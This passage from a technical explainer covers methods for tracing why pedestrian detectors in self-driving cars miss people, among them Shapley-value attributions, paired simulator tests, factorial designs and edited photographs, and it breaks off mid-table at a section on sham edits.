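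A forest has no coefficients to read, so Ponn and colleagues used Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payout among cooperating players. Here the players are the attributes, and the payout is the difference between the model's prediction for one object and its average prediction. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the attributes in the set S are known. Adding an attribute changes v, and the size of the change depends on which attributes came before. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. With two attributes there are two orders, so

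share of night = ½ [v(night) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(night, short) − v(short)].

There are 32,768 possible subsets of the 15 attributes, so Ponn and colleagues used an algorithm that exploits the structure of decision trees to save time. For one pedestrian, whom RetinaNet detected, the forest predicted a 60% chance of detection, compared with an average of 62.9%. Being close to the car and fully inside the picture raised the prediction, while being in the pedestrian class and having a small box lowered it.

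For the same person, the explanation gives short distance a positive contribution to detection and a small box a negative one, even though distance largely determines box size. A moderately near pedestrian with a moderately small box can receive two large, opposite contributions, much like the unstable coefficients of a regression. Averaged over 1,000 objects, occlusion and the detailed object class had the largest contributions, although box area had shown the widest range in recall. The rankings can differ because a range compares extreme groups, however few objects they contain, while a Shapley average reflects typical objects and splits the credit for size among box area, distance and class. Ponn and colleagues warned that the remaining dependence between attributes makes the Shapley values uncertain.

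### Dividing credit between correlated attributes

Computing v(S) requires filling in the missing attributes, because the model needs all its inputs to run. There are two common ways to do this. The marginal version draws the missing values from the whole dataset, while the conditional version draws them only from objects that share the known attributes. The two agree if the attributes are independent.

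The marginal and conditional versions give very different results in the invented test set. The model predicts a miss rate of 42% for short figures at night, against an average of 20.5%, so there are 21.5 percentage points to divide among the attributes. If we know only that it is night, the marginal version averages over the sizes of all 10,000 people and predicts 21.7%. The conditional version uses the sizes of people filmed at night, three quarters of whom are short, and predicts 33.25%. Putting both predictions into the formula gives the first two rows below.

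| Version | Points for night | Points for short |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.2 | 20.3 |
| Conditional | 6.7 | 14.8 |
| Conditional, after adding an exact copy of the night column | 4.3, and 4.3 for the copy | 12.8 |
| Causal, if darkness itself made people short in the image | 7.0 | 14.5 |

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reject conditional Shapley values because they can give credit to an attribute that the model never uses. Their example has two inputs that are always equal and a model that uses only the first. The conditional values split the credit evenly between the two inputs. The same problem occurs in the test set if we replace the model with one that predicts misses from size alone. For short figures at night, the conditional version still assigns 6 of the 21 points to night, and the marginal version assigns none.

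Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, explains this credit by showing that, with two correlated attributes, the conditional value is the average of the credits from two causal stories. In the first, night makes people short, so darkness gets the full 12.75 points by which the night prediction exceeds the average prediction. In the second, being short makes it night, so darkness gets only the 0.6 points that remain once size is known. The average of the two credits is 6.7 points. Since neither story is true of the test fleet, Rozenfeld concludes that nobody should use the conditional version on correlated data.

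*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticizes both versions. Under the conditional version, adding a redundant column changes every share. The third row of the table shows this for a column such as "street lamps lit" that always matches night. The two columns together get 8.7 points, up from 6.7 for night alone, and size gets less, although the predictions are the same. The marginal version requires running the model on impossible objects. The paper gives the example of an input that is the product of two others. Pixel height is similar, since it is focal length times body height divided by distance. Drawing distance and pixel height separately produces people 300 pixels tall at 80 m. The forest's training data contains nobody like that, so its predictions for them are arbitrary, but they still enter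 the average.

Shapley values are still used despite both problems, partly because the marginal and conditional versions suit different purposes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two versions on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted the risk that loan applicants would default, and the researchers reset each applicant's attributes to average values in the order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much more with the marginal order, because it ranks attributes by how the model uses them. The second task was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug. The conditional ranking found more of these genes, because the model used only a few from each group of correlated genes and the conditional version also gave credit to the others.

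The second task resembles the search for causes of misses. If a forest happens to split on distance wherever pixel height would have worked as well, marginal values would hide pixel height, and an engineer listing possible causes would want to see both. Conditional values can show both, but they can also credit attributes that don't cause misses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) therefore recommends marginal values for finding faults in a model, since they can separate correlated inputs, and notes that they are also much easier to calculate.

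A third version, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), uses a causal diagram to fill in the missing attributes with the values they would have if someone deliberately set the known ones. When the fleet's schedule links night and size, setting the hour to night doesn't change people's sizes, and the result matches the marginal row. If darkness made people short in the image, night would get 7.0 points. The model and data are the same in both cases, so only the diagram determines which result applies.

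### Six detectors and three measures

Kuznietsov and colleagues (2024) built on the work of Ponn and colleagues by studying only pedestrians. They compared three camera-based detectors (FCOS3D, MonoDIS and SpatialDETR) with three laser-based ones (Megvii, PointPillars and TransFusion-L). All six estimate positions in three dimensions, and a detection counted if its centre lay within 2 m of the pedestrian's. The camera-based detectors found 52% to 57% of the pedestrians, and the laser-based ones found 63% to 85%.

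They ranked the attributes using Kendall's tau, mutual information, and a random forest with conditional Shapley values. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, whatever the shape of the relation. A pedestrian's orientation had little rank correlation with misses but fairly high mutual information, so one measure isn't enough. This result would be expected if detectors do best on objects seen from the front or back and worst on those seen from the side, as Ponn and colleagues had found for road users in general.

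For the camera detectors, all three measures pointed to distance, apparent size and occlusion. Their agreement does not separate the effects of these attributes, because all three measures use the same correlated data. The forest's inputs included distance, the vertical angle the person fills and the person's real height, and any two of these nearly determine the third. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit among them, so whether distance ranks above apparent size means little.

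The laser detectors depended more on movement and missed standing, sitting and lying pedestrians more often than walking ones. For PointPillars, mutual information ranked movement, speed and occlusion near the top, whereas the Shapley values ranked them low and put the length of the pedestrian's box first, followed by distance and location. Wind direction and dew point also had a moderate influence in the forest model.

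Dew point seems unlikely to affect a laser detector much in the warm, mostly dry weather of this dataset. But each of the 150 scenes has one weather reading, so a precise dew point nearly identifies the scene. A forest can use it to pick out a street where PointPillars did badly for some other reason. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a more general problem, the Rashomon effect. Several forests can predict misses equally well while relying on different attributes, so the explanation of any one forest need not reflect causes.

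### Shapley values within distance zones

The largest study of this kind, *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, October 2026), labelled about 400,000 objects from nuScenes, Waymo and KITTI by whether the camera detector StreamPETR and the laser detector TransFusion-L each found them. Among the pedestrians in nuScenes, both detectors found 28.4%, only the camera detector found 13.7%, only the laser detector found 20.8%, and neither found 37.1%. The camera detector therefore missed about 58% of the pedestrians. The share of all objects that both detectors missed rose from 5.2% within 10 m to 58.3% beyond 50 m.

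Cao and colleagues then trained gradient-boosted trees, a method related to random forests that adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The model predicted the outcome from attributes such as distance, direction, class, visibility, box volume and the number of laser points on the object. They used each scene for either training or testing, but not both. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.691 over the four outcomes. It was lowest, at 0.45, for objects that only the camera detector had found.

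Their main change to the method was to calculate Shapley values separately in four distance zones, filling in missing attributes only from objects in the same zone. With the whole dataset as reference, a pedestrian at 45 m would receive laser point counts from trucks next to the car. The most important attribute differed from zone to zone:

| Distance from the car | Leading attribute | Share of total importance |
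|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | number of laser points | 0.36 |
| 10 to 30 m | object class | 0.23 |
| 30 to 50 m | box volume | 0.34 |
| Over 50 m | distance | 0.40 |

Over all zones together, the order was laser points, distance, class, which matched the order in none of the individual zones. The sequence in the table did not change when Cao and colleagues moved the zone boundaries. The rankings within zones barely changed when they switched to a conditional method of filling in missing attributes (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96). When they replaced each method's top three attributes with zone averages, the three chosen by their own method changed the predictions 5% to 34% more than the three chosen by conditional Shapley values for the whole dataset. They concede that this test favours a method that works by zone.

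Stratifying by distance is a sensible precaution, but it affects how much credit each attribute gets. An attribute that hardly varies within a stratum gets little credit there, even if it causes misses. Distance ranked fourth in the nearest zone, where it can vary by at most 10 m, and it has more room to vary in the open-ended zone beyond 50 m. Cao and colleagues saw the same effect with direction, whose share fell from 0.07–0.12 to 0.03–0.07 when they also stratified by front and rear.

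The study also found that attributes interact. The interaction between distance and the number of laser points had a mean size of 0.087, larger than the main effect of direction (0.049), though direction is one of the weaker attributes. Far objects with many laser points are rare, so the model has little data on that combination.

The table of leading attributes doesn't apply directly to missed pedestrians because it covers all classes, and class and box volume mostly separate pedestrians and traffic cones from cars and trucks. Among pedestrians alone, class is constant and volume varies much less, so neither could rank high for the same reason. The number of laser points depends on distance, size and occlusion, which makes it a mediator for all three, and a camera detector doesn't receive it. Cao and colleagues left out light and weather because datasets record them for whole scenes, and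 a scene label cannot explain why a camera detector found one person in the rain and missed another in the same scene.

### Columns in a table and people in a street

Some authors call the marginal version of Shapley values "interventional", which makes it sound like the answer to a causal question. Janzing and colleagues use the intervention only to change an input of the fitted model, and they make no claim about how the real attributes behind those inputs influence one another. In a forest that predicts misses, changing "distance" from 40 m to 20 m overwrites one cell in a table. Pixel height stays at 45, the visible share stays the same, and the detector does not run again. If the pedestrian had really walked towards the car, her pixel height would have doubled and she would have come out from behind a parked van.

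The detector receives pixels, whereas the forest only predicts the detector's successes and failures from a table of each object's attributes. Ponn and colleagues note that altering a few pixels could make the detector fail without changing the forest's prediction, because no attribute would have changed. The table also omits more ordinary image properties, such as the outline of a coat against a hedge. If one of these causes misses and tends to occur at night, every version of the Shapley value attributes its effect to night.

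Learned models are more reliable when they replace the stratum averages in the adjustment formula. The investigator picks the attributes from the causal diagram, as for a regression, trains the forest, and predicts each person's miss rate twice, once with the attribute under study and once without it. She then averages the differences to get a miss rate gap for a stated population, without dividing credit among the attributes. A weak attribute such as night may go unused in most of the trees, which pulls the estimated gap towards zero. The forest will also predict a miss rate for a child at 60 m in the rain even if the data contain no such child, so here too the investigator has to count the people in each stratum first.

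## Changing one attribute at a time in simulation

In a driving simulator, an engineer can move a pedestrian, render the street again and run the detector on the new image. Pixel height and occlusion then change as they would on a real street, whereas editing the distance in a table of attributes leaves them unchanged. The engineer also controls where the parked cars stand and what time of day it is, so only distance and the attributes it affects change. The drawback is that the results apply to rendered people on rendered streets, and extending them to real ones requires further argument.

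### Rendering the same scene twice

Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, put the idea into a formula. They tested image classifiers, which name the object in a picture instead of locating it, but the formula suits any network:

image = g(θ, ψ, κ).

Here g is the simulator and θ is the attribute under study. ψ stands for settings that vary from scene to scene, such as the figure and the lighting, and κ for settings that never vary, such as the camera's focal length. In a paired test, θ takes two values while ψ and κ stay the same. For pedestrians, this means four steps:

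1. Draw a few hundred scenes from the streets, hours and weather that the question is about. Save each as a complete description: map, camera, light, every figure and vehicle, and the random seed, which is the number from which the simulator derives its chance events.
2. Render each scene once with each value of the attribute, and change no other entry in the description.
3. Run the same detector at the same confidence threshold on both images.
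4. Record for each pedestrian in the description whether the detector found or missed the figure in each image.

With a different seed, the pedestrian's clothes might change between the two images, or a cyclist might appear only in the second. An engineer can check for this by rendering every scene twice with the same seed and the same attributes. If the detector's result differs in 10 of 500 pairs, the seed does not control everything, and an apparent effect of one or two percentage points may be noise.

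If the car reacts to the detector, it may brake for the adult but not for the child, and the camera views in the two runs will differ from that moment on. To study misses, the engineer should therefore drive the car along the same recorded path in both runs and keep the detector's output from affecting it.

### A worked example with 500 pairs

Suppose an engineer renders 500 scenes, each with one pedestrian, by day and again in the dark.

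| | Found in the dark | Missed in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Found by day | 385 | 60 |
| Missed by day | 15 | 40 |

The detector misses 55 pedestrians by day (11%) and 100 in the dark (20%). The 425 scenes with the same result both times cancel out, so the effect of darkness is

(60 − 15) / 500 = 9 percentage points.

Its standard error is

√[(60 + 15) − (60 − 15)² / 500] / 500 = 1.7 points,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.3 points. The usual test for such data is McNemar's, which uses only the scenes where the two results differ:

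(60 − 15)² / (60 + 15) = 27.

If darkness made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty and reach 27 less than once in a million.

Two separate sets of 500 scenes with the same miss rates would give a margin of error of ±4.5 points, because the streets and figures would differ between the sets as well as the light. The engineer would need about 900 scenes for each condition to match the precision of the paired result.

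Removing confounders matters more than the gain in precision. In pairs matched from recorded data, an unrecorded attribute such as a cluttered background can still explain the gap. In simulation, the wall behind the pedestrian is the same in both images. In the 60 scenes, the detector missed a person in the dark and found the same person in the light, a comparison that recordings never contain. The only remaining doubts about the cause are whether something else changed together with the light and whether the rendered images resemble real ones closely enough.

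Darkness changed the outcome in 75 scenes, or 15%, which the net effect of 9 points does not show. The 15 scenes in which darkness helped are worth inspecting. They may contain low sun behind the pedestrian or a hard shadow across the body, or the detector's confidence may have been close to the threshold in both images. The confidence scores are therefore worth recording too. With a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.55 counts as found in both images, although most of the margin is gone.

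Ruiz and colleagues use a different measure for the same kind of data. They choose a reference condition in which objects are easy to recognise and calculate the share of correct answers in that condition that remain correct after the attribute changes. With daylight as the reference, that share is 385 of 445, or 87%. The measure leaves out objects that a network fails to recognise even under ideal conditions, perhaps only because they are computer-generated. It also leaves out the 15 scenes in which darkness helped. When two detectors are compared, each is scored only on the scenes it got right in the reference condition, so the weaker one may be scored on easier scenes.

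### One attribute at a time or every combination

An engineer with several suspected attributes can start from one baseline setting and change a single attribute in each run, or she can render every combination of values, which statisticians call a factorial design. With five distances, four fractions of the body visible, three light levels, three kinds of clothing and two pedestrian figures, the first approach needs 13 settings, including the baseline, and the second needs 360.

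| Design | Settings | Images with 500 scenes per setting |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute at a time | 1 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 13 | 6,500 |
| Every combination | 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 360 | 180,000 |

The cheaper design relies on the assumption that the effect of each attribute is the same whatever the values of the others. An invented example shows what happens when it is not:

| Miss rate | Light coat | Dark coat |
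|---|---|---|
| Day | 3% | 3% |
| Night | 4% | 45% |

From a baseline of a light coat by day, changing only the coat adds nothing and changing only the hour adds 1 point. The engineer would clear both attributes and expect a miss rate of 4% for a dark coat at night. The interaction is

45 − 4 − 3 + 3 = 41 points,

and it appears only in the fourth setting, which she never rendered. Had she chosen a light coat at night as the baseline, the same change of coat would have added 41 points. A test of one attribute at a time therefore measures that attribute's effect at the baseline and nowhere else.

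*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that renders objects under any combination of pose, background, zoom and other settings. In its tests, ResNet-18, an image classifier from 2015, was usually very accurate on an orange shown at double zoom, but it failed at that zoom in front of one well-lit mountain landscape. Testing zoom and background separately would not have revealed this failure.

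Factorial designs also use each image to estimate the effect of every attribute. With three attributes of two values each and 800 images, the one-at-a-time design puts 200 images into each of four settings, so each effect compares 200 images with 200 others. The factorial design puts 100 into each of eight settings. Half of the 800 images show a dark coat and half a light one, and the other two attributes are split the same way, so each average effect compares 400 images with 400 others. The one-at-a-time design would need 1,600 images for the same precision.

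When the full grid is too large, engineers can render a carefully chosen part of it. For five attributes with two values each, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to estimate the effect of each attribute and every interaction between two attributes, if interactions among three or more are negligible.

Averages from a balanced grid can still mislead. In the coat example, the average effect of a dark coat is 20.5 points, which doesn't match the effect by day or at night. The grid also gives night half of the weight, whatever its share of real traffic. The engineer should report the effect for each light level, or weight the cells by how often they occur on the streets in question, as in the adjustment formula for recorded data.

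### Children, distance, clothing and fog in CARLA

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated tests to illustrate a method for revising the requirements of machine learning systems. In the CARLA simulator, a car brakes when its detector reports a pedestrian with enough confidence. The detector was YOLOv5s, the small version of a 2020 design, trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

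| Test | What varied | What stayed fixed | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | adult or child, clothing, crossing direction, place | weather | 25 in total | unreliable for adults and children |
| E1 | adult or child | weather, clothing contrast | not stated | confidence consistently too low to brake for children, fairly stable for adults |
| E2 | long or short distance, crossing direction, adult or child | weather, walking speed, place, clothing | 15 per combination | failures at short distance, including with an adult |
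| E3 | brightness and contrast of clothing, adult or child | weather, speed, direction, place | 15 each | adults mostly detected, with at least one late braking for bright clothing; children unreliable |
| E4 | adult or child, in 50% fog | distance, direction, speed, clothing, place | 5 per figure type | children always missed, adults sometimes detected late |

E0 has too few runs to show which attribute causes the misses. Even if each of its four attributes had only two values, there would be 16 combinations, with fewer than two runs each on average. Adults were detected unreliably in E0, but in later tests they were fairly stable (E1) and mostly detected whatever they wore (E3). Clothing alone therefore does not seem to explain the unreliable detection of adults in E0, which leaves the place, the direction, or some combination of attributes.

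Bennaceur and colleagues suspect that background clutter, in combination with other attributes, contributed to the failure with an adult at short distance in E2. E2 could not test this because it kept the place fixed. A test would place the same adult at short and long distance in front of both a plain and a cluttered background.

The fog test has a ceiling effect. The detector already failed on children in clear weather, so fog could not add failures, and E4 gives evidence about fog's harm only for adults. Bennaceur and colleagues did see the detector's confidence fall substantially, and confidence is the better measure here. They could also have placed the children at a distance where the detector finds them in clear weather and added the fog there.

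The small number of runs also limits the conclusions. If the detector fails in 5 runs out of 5, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate extends down to 48%. If it succeeds in 15 out of 15, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. Those limits assume independent runs. With place, clothing, speed, direction and distance all fixed, the 15 runs of one E2 combination show much the same scene, so they measure the simulator's randomness more than the variation between streets. One run on each of fifteen different streets would have been more informative.

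The outcome also differs from a miss, because Bennaceur and colleagues judged the runs by braking and detection confidence. A car can brake too late for a person the detector found, especially at short distance. They call for repeated runs, fixed test budgets, common safety metrics and statistical analysis before anyone makes stronger claims from such tests.

### Replacing an adult with a child

Bennaceur and colleagues conclude from E1 that small size is an obstacle to detection. Size probably contributes, but swapping the figures changed several attributes at once. At the same distance, CARLA's child figures have about half the pixel height of its adults. They also have different proportions, and possibly a different pose and different clothes. E1 fixed the contrast of the clothing but not its cut or colour. The test therefore approximates the total effect of replacing one figure with the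 other, but it doesn't isolate the direct effect of any single difference between them.

In a simulator, the engineer can resize the figures to compare adults and children at the same distance and pixel height, which recorded data from one camera never allow. She renders every scene four times, with an adult figure and a child figure each shown at 1.8 m and at 0.9 m tall. She can then separate the effect of size from that of proportions, pose and clothing by subtracting miss rates, as in the invented example of people at 35 m.

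An adult 0.9 m tall is unrealistic, and a detector may also react to how odd the figure looks next to a car. Moving the child closer is a more natural check. If the detector still misses the child at half the distance, where the figure is as tall in the image as the adult was, small size cannot be the whole explanation. However, moving the child also changes the background around the figure, which could affect detection too.

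Each version also needs several figures, because a single child figure has one shirt and one haircut, and the result may be due to those rather than to the figure being a child. An earlier CARLA study found that detection was weak for one figure but could not determine whether its clothes or its build were responsible.

### Letting a language model choose the change

Engineers who test only the attributes they list will miss any they forgot. In *Causal Scene BERT*, Resnick, Litany and colleagues (2022) automated the choice of which attributes to change. They described each CARLA scene as a sequence of numbers, using 10 numbers for the weather, 5 for the camera, 15 for the test car and 17 for each additional road user. They then trained a masked language model, a network that fills in hidden entries of a sequence, on many scenes. To change a scene, they hid one entry, let the model propose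 a plausible replacement, and rendered the scene again.

They did this for 10,000 scenes and ran a Faster R-CNN that they had trained on simulated images. Each scene received a score between 0 and 1, and a change counted as important if it moved the score by at least 0.2. The table shows how often changes involving a given vehicle or weather were important, counting changes to that value that lowered the score and changes away from it that raised the score. The last column gives the result when a random choice replaced the language model.

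| Value involved | Scenes | Important, language model | Important, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamondback bicycle | 123 | 24.4% | 15.8% |
| Gazelle bicycle | 122 | 18.9% | 18.7% |
| Cloudy and dark | 36 | 19.4% | not listed |
| Kawasaki motorcycle | 92 | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Tesla Cybertruck | 94 | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Citroën C3 | 188 | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Mercedes coupé | 206 | 1.0% | 3.8% |

Bicycles stand out under both methods. Resnick and colleagues then built separate test sets with many bicycles, and the detector did poorly on those too. The result for dark weather was not confirmed, because the detector performed strongly on a test set made entirely of cloudy, dark scenes. The table's figure for that weather is based on 7 of 36 scenes, so the disagreement may be due to chance.

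Even for the bicycles, Resnick and colleagues say only that they have narrowed down the cause. Replacing a car with a bicycle may hurt performance because the detector is weak on bicycles, or because it misses another vehicle that the car had hidden. They similarly left position changes out of their results because the moved vehicle often ended up outside the picture and the outcome depended on what had been behind it.

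Their scoring rule adds to the ambiguity because it covers the whole scene. It multiplies the confidence of each box the detector returns by the box's overlap with the true box, then averages over all returned boxes. An object that gets no box is left out of the average. If a detector finds two cars with a product of 0.9 each and then loses one, the average stays at 0.9. A study of missed pedestrians should instead record whether the detector finds each person, keeping results for the person whose attribute changed separate from results for everyone else.

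Resnick and colleagues also tested for interactions by making two changes in a row. On its own, a change involving sunny weather with puddles was important in 5.4% of scenes, and one involving the Kawasaki motorcycle in 6.5%. Making the road sunny with puddles and then adding the motorcycle lowered the score by at least 0.2 in 60.3% of 73 scenes. That is too far above 12%, the sum of the separate rates, to be chance. The two attributes may interact strongly, but the procedure had also changed. The first change was now picked at random from a short list, and the language model's second proposals no longer resembled ordinary scenes. Resnick and colleagues write that they are not sure why the rates were so high.

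### Scenes that could not occur

The language model was meant to avoid implausible scenes. Random changes had an important effect in 13.2% of cases, compared with 10.2% for changes the model proposed, and the gap was widest for ordinary cars. Resnick and colleagues think this is because random changes produce scenes unlike those the detector was trained on. Somebody would have to sort out the extra failures by hand, and retraining the detector on them would teach it about unrealistic traffic.

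Plausibility depends more on combinations of attribute values than on single values. Rain and dry asphalt are each plausible, but rain on dry asphalt isn't. The same goes for a city street at midnight with every lamp off, or a pedestrian in a T-shirt in a snowstorm. A factorial grid produces many such combinations, and the engineer should delete them before averaging the results.

But a filter that keeps only likely scenes can remove the ones that matter most. A child alone on a main road at night is rare in any training set, so a model that imitates the set will seldom generate that scene. Moreover, the language model learned the mix of traffic and weather that Resnick and colleagues had put into the simulator. Bennaceur and colleagues instead use explicit limits, counting a failure only if the scene is physically possible and within the conditions in which the car is meant to work. This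 rule excludes extreme fog as outside the intended conditions but keeps 50% fog, however rare it is.

### One setting, several image properties

Even a plausible change can alter more than the engineer intended. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, shows a street rendered at different times of day, where changing that one setting dramatically changed the illumination of the whole scene and the contrast between objects. Moving the sun also moves the shadows, and it may change whether the wall behind the pedestrian is bright or dark.

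Switching a simulated scene from day to night also changes its contrast and shadows. These changes belong in the test if the engineer wants to measure the total effect of nightfall, because they are mediators, meaning that nightfall affects the detector partly through them. But the simulator has to produce all the mediators. If it only dims the picture and leaves out the blur and noise of a real camera, the test will probably understate the harm. Hagn reports that a segmentation network did worse as he and his colleagues added more noise to the images. To find out which part of darkness harms detection, the engineer has to vary brightness, noise and blur separately, as three attributes in a factorial design.

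Ruiz and colleagues met the same difficulty and added a second test to address it. They compared two families of image classifiers, ConvNext and Swin, on 92 models of household objects in a simulated kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting. In one test, the camera circled the object, which showed it from new sides but also put the main light, often a window, behind the camera instead of behind the object. In the other, the camera stayed still and the object turned, so the lighting stayed fixed. ConvNext did better in both, but its lead was smaller when only the object turned. Ruiz and colleagues infer that part of its lead in the first test came from handling changes in light better. That is reasonable, but circling the object also changed the background, which may account for some of the difference.

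Changing the viewpoint can also bring another attribute into view. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that their classifier recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. They suspected that it had learned from pictures of mugs with coffee in them. To test this, they kept each viewpoint fixed and filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's answer stayed the same for all the liquids at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The contents therefore affected the classification, and an engineer who had blamed the view from above would have named the wrong attribute.

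Adding occlusion to a simulated scene also adds the object that causes it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes CARLA tests with a stop sign at four levels of occlusion, some of them produced by an ambulance standing in different positions. The ambulance covers part of the sign, but it also adds a large, bright vehicle to the image. The same problem arises in a pedestrian test that compares an image without a van to one in which a parked van covers the pedestrian's legs. A third image, with the van right beside the pedestrian but not covering any part of the body, can separate the two effects. If the detector misses the pedestrian only when the van covers the legs, the occlusion caused the miss. If it also misses the pedestrian in the third image, the van's presence is enough to cause a miss.

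### Misses that the rendering produces

Some failures come from the simulator. Leclerc and colleagues first checked their 16 object models in simple poses on a white background. The classifier recognised the simulated baseball every time and the simulated mug 13.4% of the time, compared with 66% of baseballs and 42% of mugs in ordinary photographs. Any further test with that mug therefore starts from an object model that the classifier rarely recognises.

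A poor simulated figure can make an attribute's effect look larger or smaller than it is, even though the figure appears in both images of a pair. Suppose a detector gives real adults a confidence of 0.90 and a simulator's adults 0.55, with the threshold at 0.50. Light fog that lowers confidence by 0.10 would leave the real adults detected but make the detector miss every simulated one, so the simulator would exaggerate the effect of fog. If the simulated adults started at 0.45 instead, the detector would miss them with and without fog, and fog would appear harmless. The children in the tests by Bennaceur and colleagues may be an example of the second case. The detector was trained on photographs, and E1 doesn't show whether it failed on small people or on CARLA's child figures.

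Labels can also cause errors, because a simulator records everyone's position, including people entirely behind a wall, and labelling someone invisible produces a miss that no detector could avoid. Resnick and colleagues found CARLA's suggested labelling method unreliable for occluded objects, so they kept only objects at least 30 pixels tall, no more than 250 m away and at least 20% visible. In a paired test, such a filter can remove a pedestrian from only one image. If the change raises the hidden share of a pedestrian from 75% to 85%, the filter drops that pedestrian from the second image's labels, and a miss there isn't counted. The engineer should use the first image to choose which pedestrians to count, and keep them in the labels for both.

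Newer methods replace the simulator with image generators, which produce more natural pictures but allow less exact control. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, drew a road with two cars from above, projected it into the driver's view, and used a generator to fill in the surroundings. They set the position, angle, type, colour and size of each car. They made 1,200 such scenes and generated nine images of each with different random seeds.

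The seeds serve a different purpose here than in a simulator, because the generator fills in the trees, the sky and everything else that the plan leaves open. Boreiko and colleagues therefore took the median result over the nine images, so that a failure counts only if it persists when these details change. The median protects against a defect in one image, but not against a defect that the generator produces every time.

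Such defects are common enough that Boreiko and colleagues compared four generators on 120 scenes before choosing one. Some generators enlarged the cars, changed their colours, or placed them where no car could drive. Enlargement can make a correct detection count as a miss. If a generator makes a car one and a half times as long but the label keeps the old length, a detector that outlines the generated car perfectly has an overlap of only 0.67 with the label. This counts as a detection at the usual threshold of 0.5 but as a miss at 0.75.

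They then tested several detectors published between 2020 and 2024. YOLOv5x6 had a higher average precision on ordinary photographs than a modern version of Faster R-CNN (54.1 against 46.7), but it did worse on the generated scenes, with a failure score of 31.5 against 11.2, where lower is better. In one scene, the Faster R-CNN version mistook a partly hidden black sports car for a boat, and a few small changes, including a different colour, corrected the error. The study covers only cars, and pedestrians are harder to generate convincingly because their shape changes as they walk.

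Boreiko and colleagues checked whether the results hold outside generated images by cutting cars out of real photographs and sliding one in front of another, which gave 600 images with known occlusion. The rank correlation between the results on real and generated cars averaged 0.91 over the degrees of occlusion. A rank correlation compares only orderings, so occlusion could still do much more harm in one set than in the other. The check covered only side views, and occlusion was the only attribute tested.

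Leclerc and colleagues compared simulated and real failures more strictly. They scanned a real room, rendered household objects in it, and picked ten renderings of each object, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. Then they photographed the real objects in the same positions in the room. The classifier's success or failure on the photograph matched the rendering in 85% of cases. Because half of the renderings were failures, chance agreement would have been about 50%. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to render. Reflective vests or wet coats may cause similar trouble in a simulated street.

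## Changing one attribute in photographs and on test tracks

Working with real images avoids rendering errors. An engineer can take a photograph in which the detector finds a pedestrian, change one attribute with editing software and run the detector again. She can also set up the scene on a test track, with a real camera and a mannequin, and change the attribute there. Editing is inexpensive, but it leaves traces that may affect the detector. Track tests use real light, but they allow few runs and often show only whether the car braked.

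### What each edit changes besides its target

To shrink a pedestrian, the software cuts out the figure, fills the hole and pastes back a smaller copy. The position of the copy matters as much as its size. On a flat road, a person's feet appear

focal length × camera height / distance

pixels below the horizon. Suppose the focal length is 2,000 pixels and the camera is 1.5 m above the road. A man 1.75 m tall and 17.5 m away is 200 pixels tall, with his feet 171 pixels below the horizon. At 35 m he would be 100 pixels tall, with his feet 86 pixels below it. If the engineer halves the figure but leaves the feet where they were, the photograph shows a man 88 cm tall at 17.5 m. She has changed his body height, and to change his distance she also has to move his feet up the image.

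The smaller copy also has too little random noise, because halving a figure's height and width averages every four pixels into one, which halves the noise. A real person at 35 m would have the full noise, so the edit probably understates the harm of distance. Shrinking the whole photograph keeps everything in proportion, but many detectors first rescale each image to a fixed size, which would make the people large again, only blurrier. A plain border around the smaller photograph prevents this.

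An engineer can paste a bin or a parked car over a pedestrian to hide an exact share of the body. The edit also adds an object with its own edges, sharpness and lighting, usually without a shadow on the ground. A grey rectangle adds fewer visual features, but it resembles nothing in the training images.

Darkening a daytime photograph leaves it with daytime noise. Light arrives as separate photons, and if a pixel collects N of them on average, the count varies by about √N. A pixel that collects 1,000 photons varies by about 3%, and one that collects a tenth as many varies by 10%. Scaling down the pixel values afterwards leaves the variation at 3%. The darkened photograph also keeps the shadows cast by the sun and has no light from headlights.

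Moving a person to another background keeps the pose and clothes but can change the contrast with the surroundings, and the light on the person may no longer match the light in the scene. The feet can also be in the wrong position, which makes the person look far too tall or too short.

Generative models can repaint part of a photograph from a description, for example to turn a dark coat into a reflective vest. Many are diffusion models, which generate an image by removing random noise step by step, often in a compressed version of the image. Stable Diffusion, a widely used one, compresses each side by a factor of eight, so a pedestrian 40 pixels tall becomes five cells tall. Compressing and restoring the image can change a face or hand that small even when no edit is requested. The model may also alter the person's pose or build along with the coat, so the engineer should measure the figure's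 height and outline before and after the edit and discard pairs in which they differ.

### The sham edit

A sham edit puts the photograph through the same processing as a real edit but leaves the attribute unchanged, so any new misses come from the processing. It works like sham surgery, in which a comparison group gets the anaesthetic and the incision without the repair.

| Edit | Sham edit |
|---|---|
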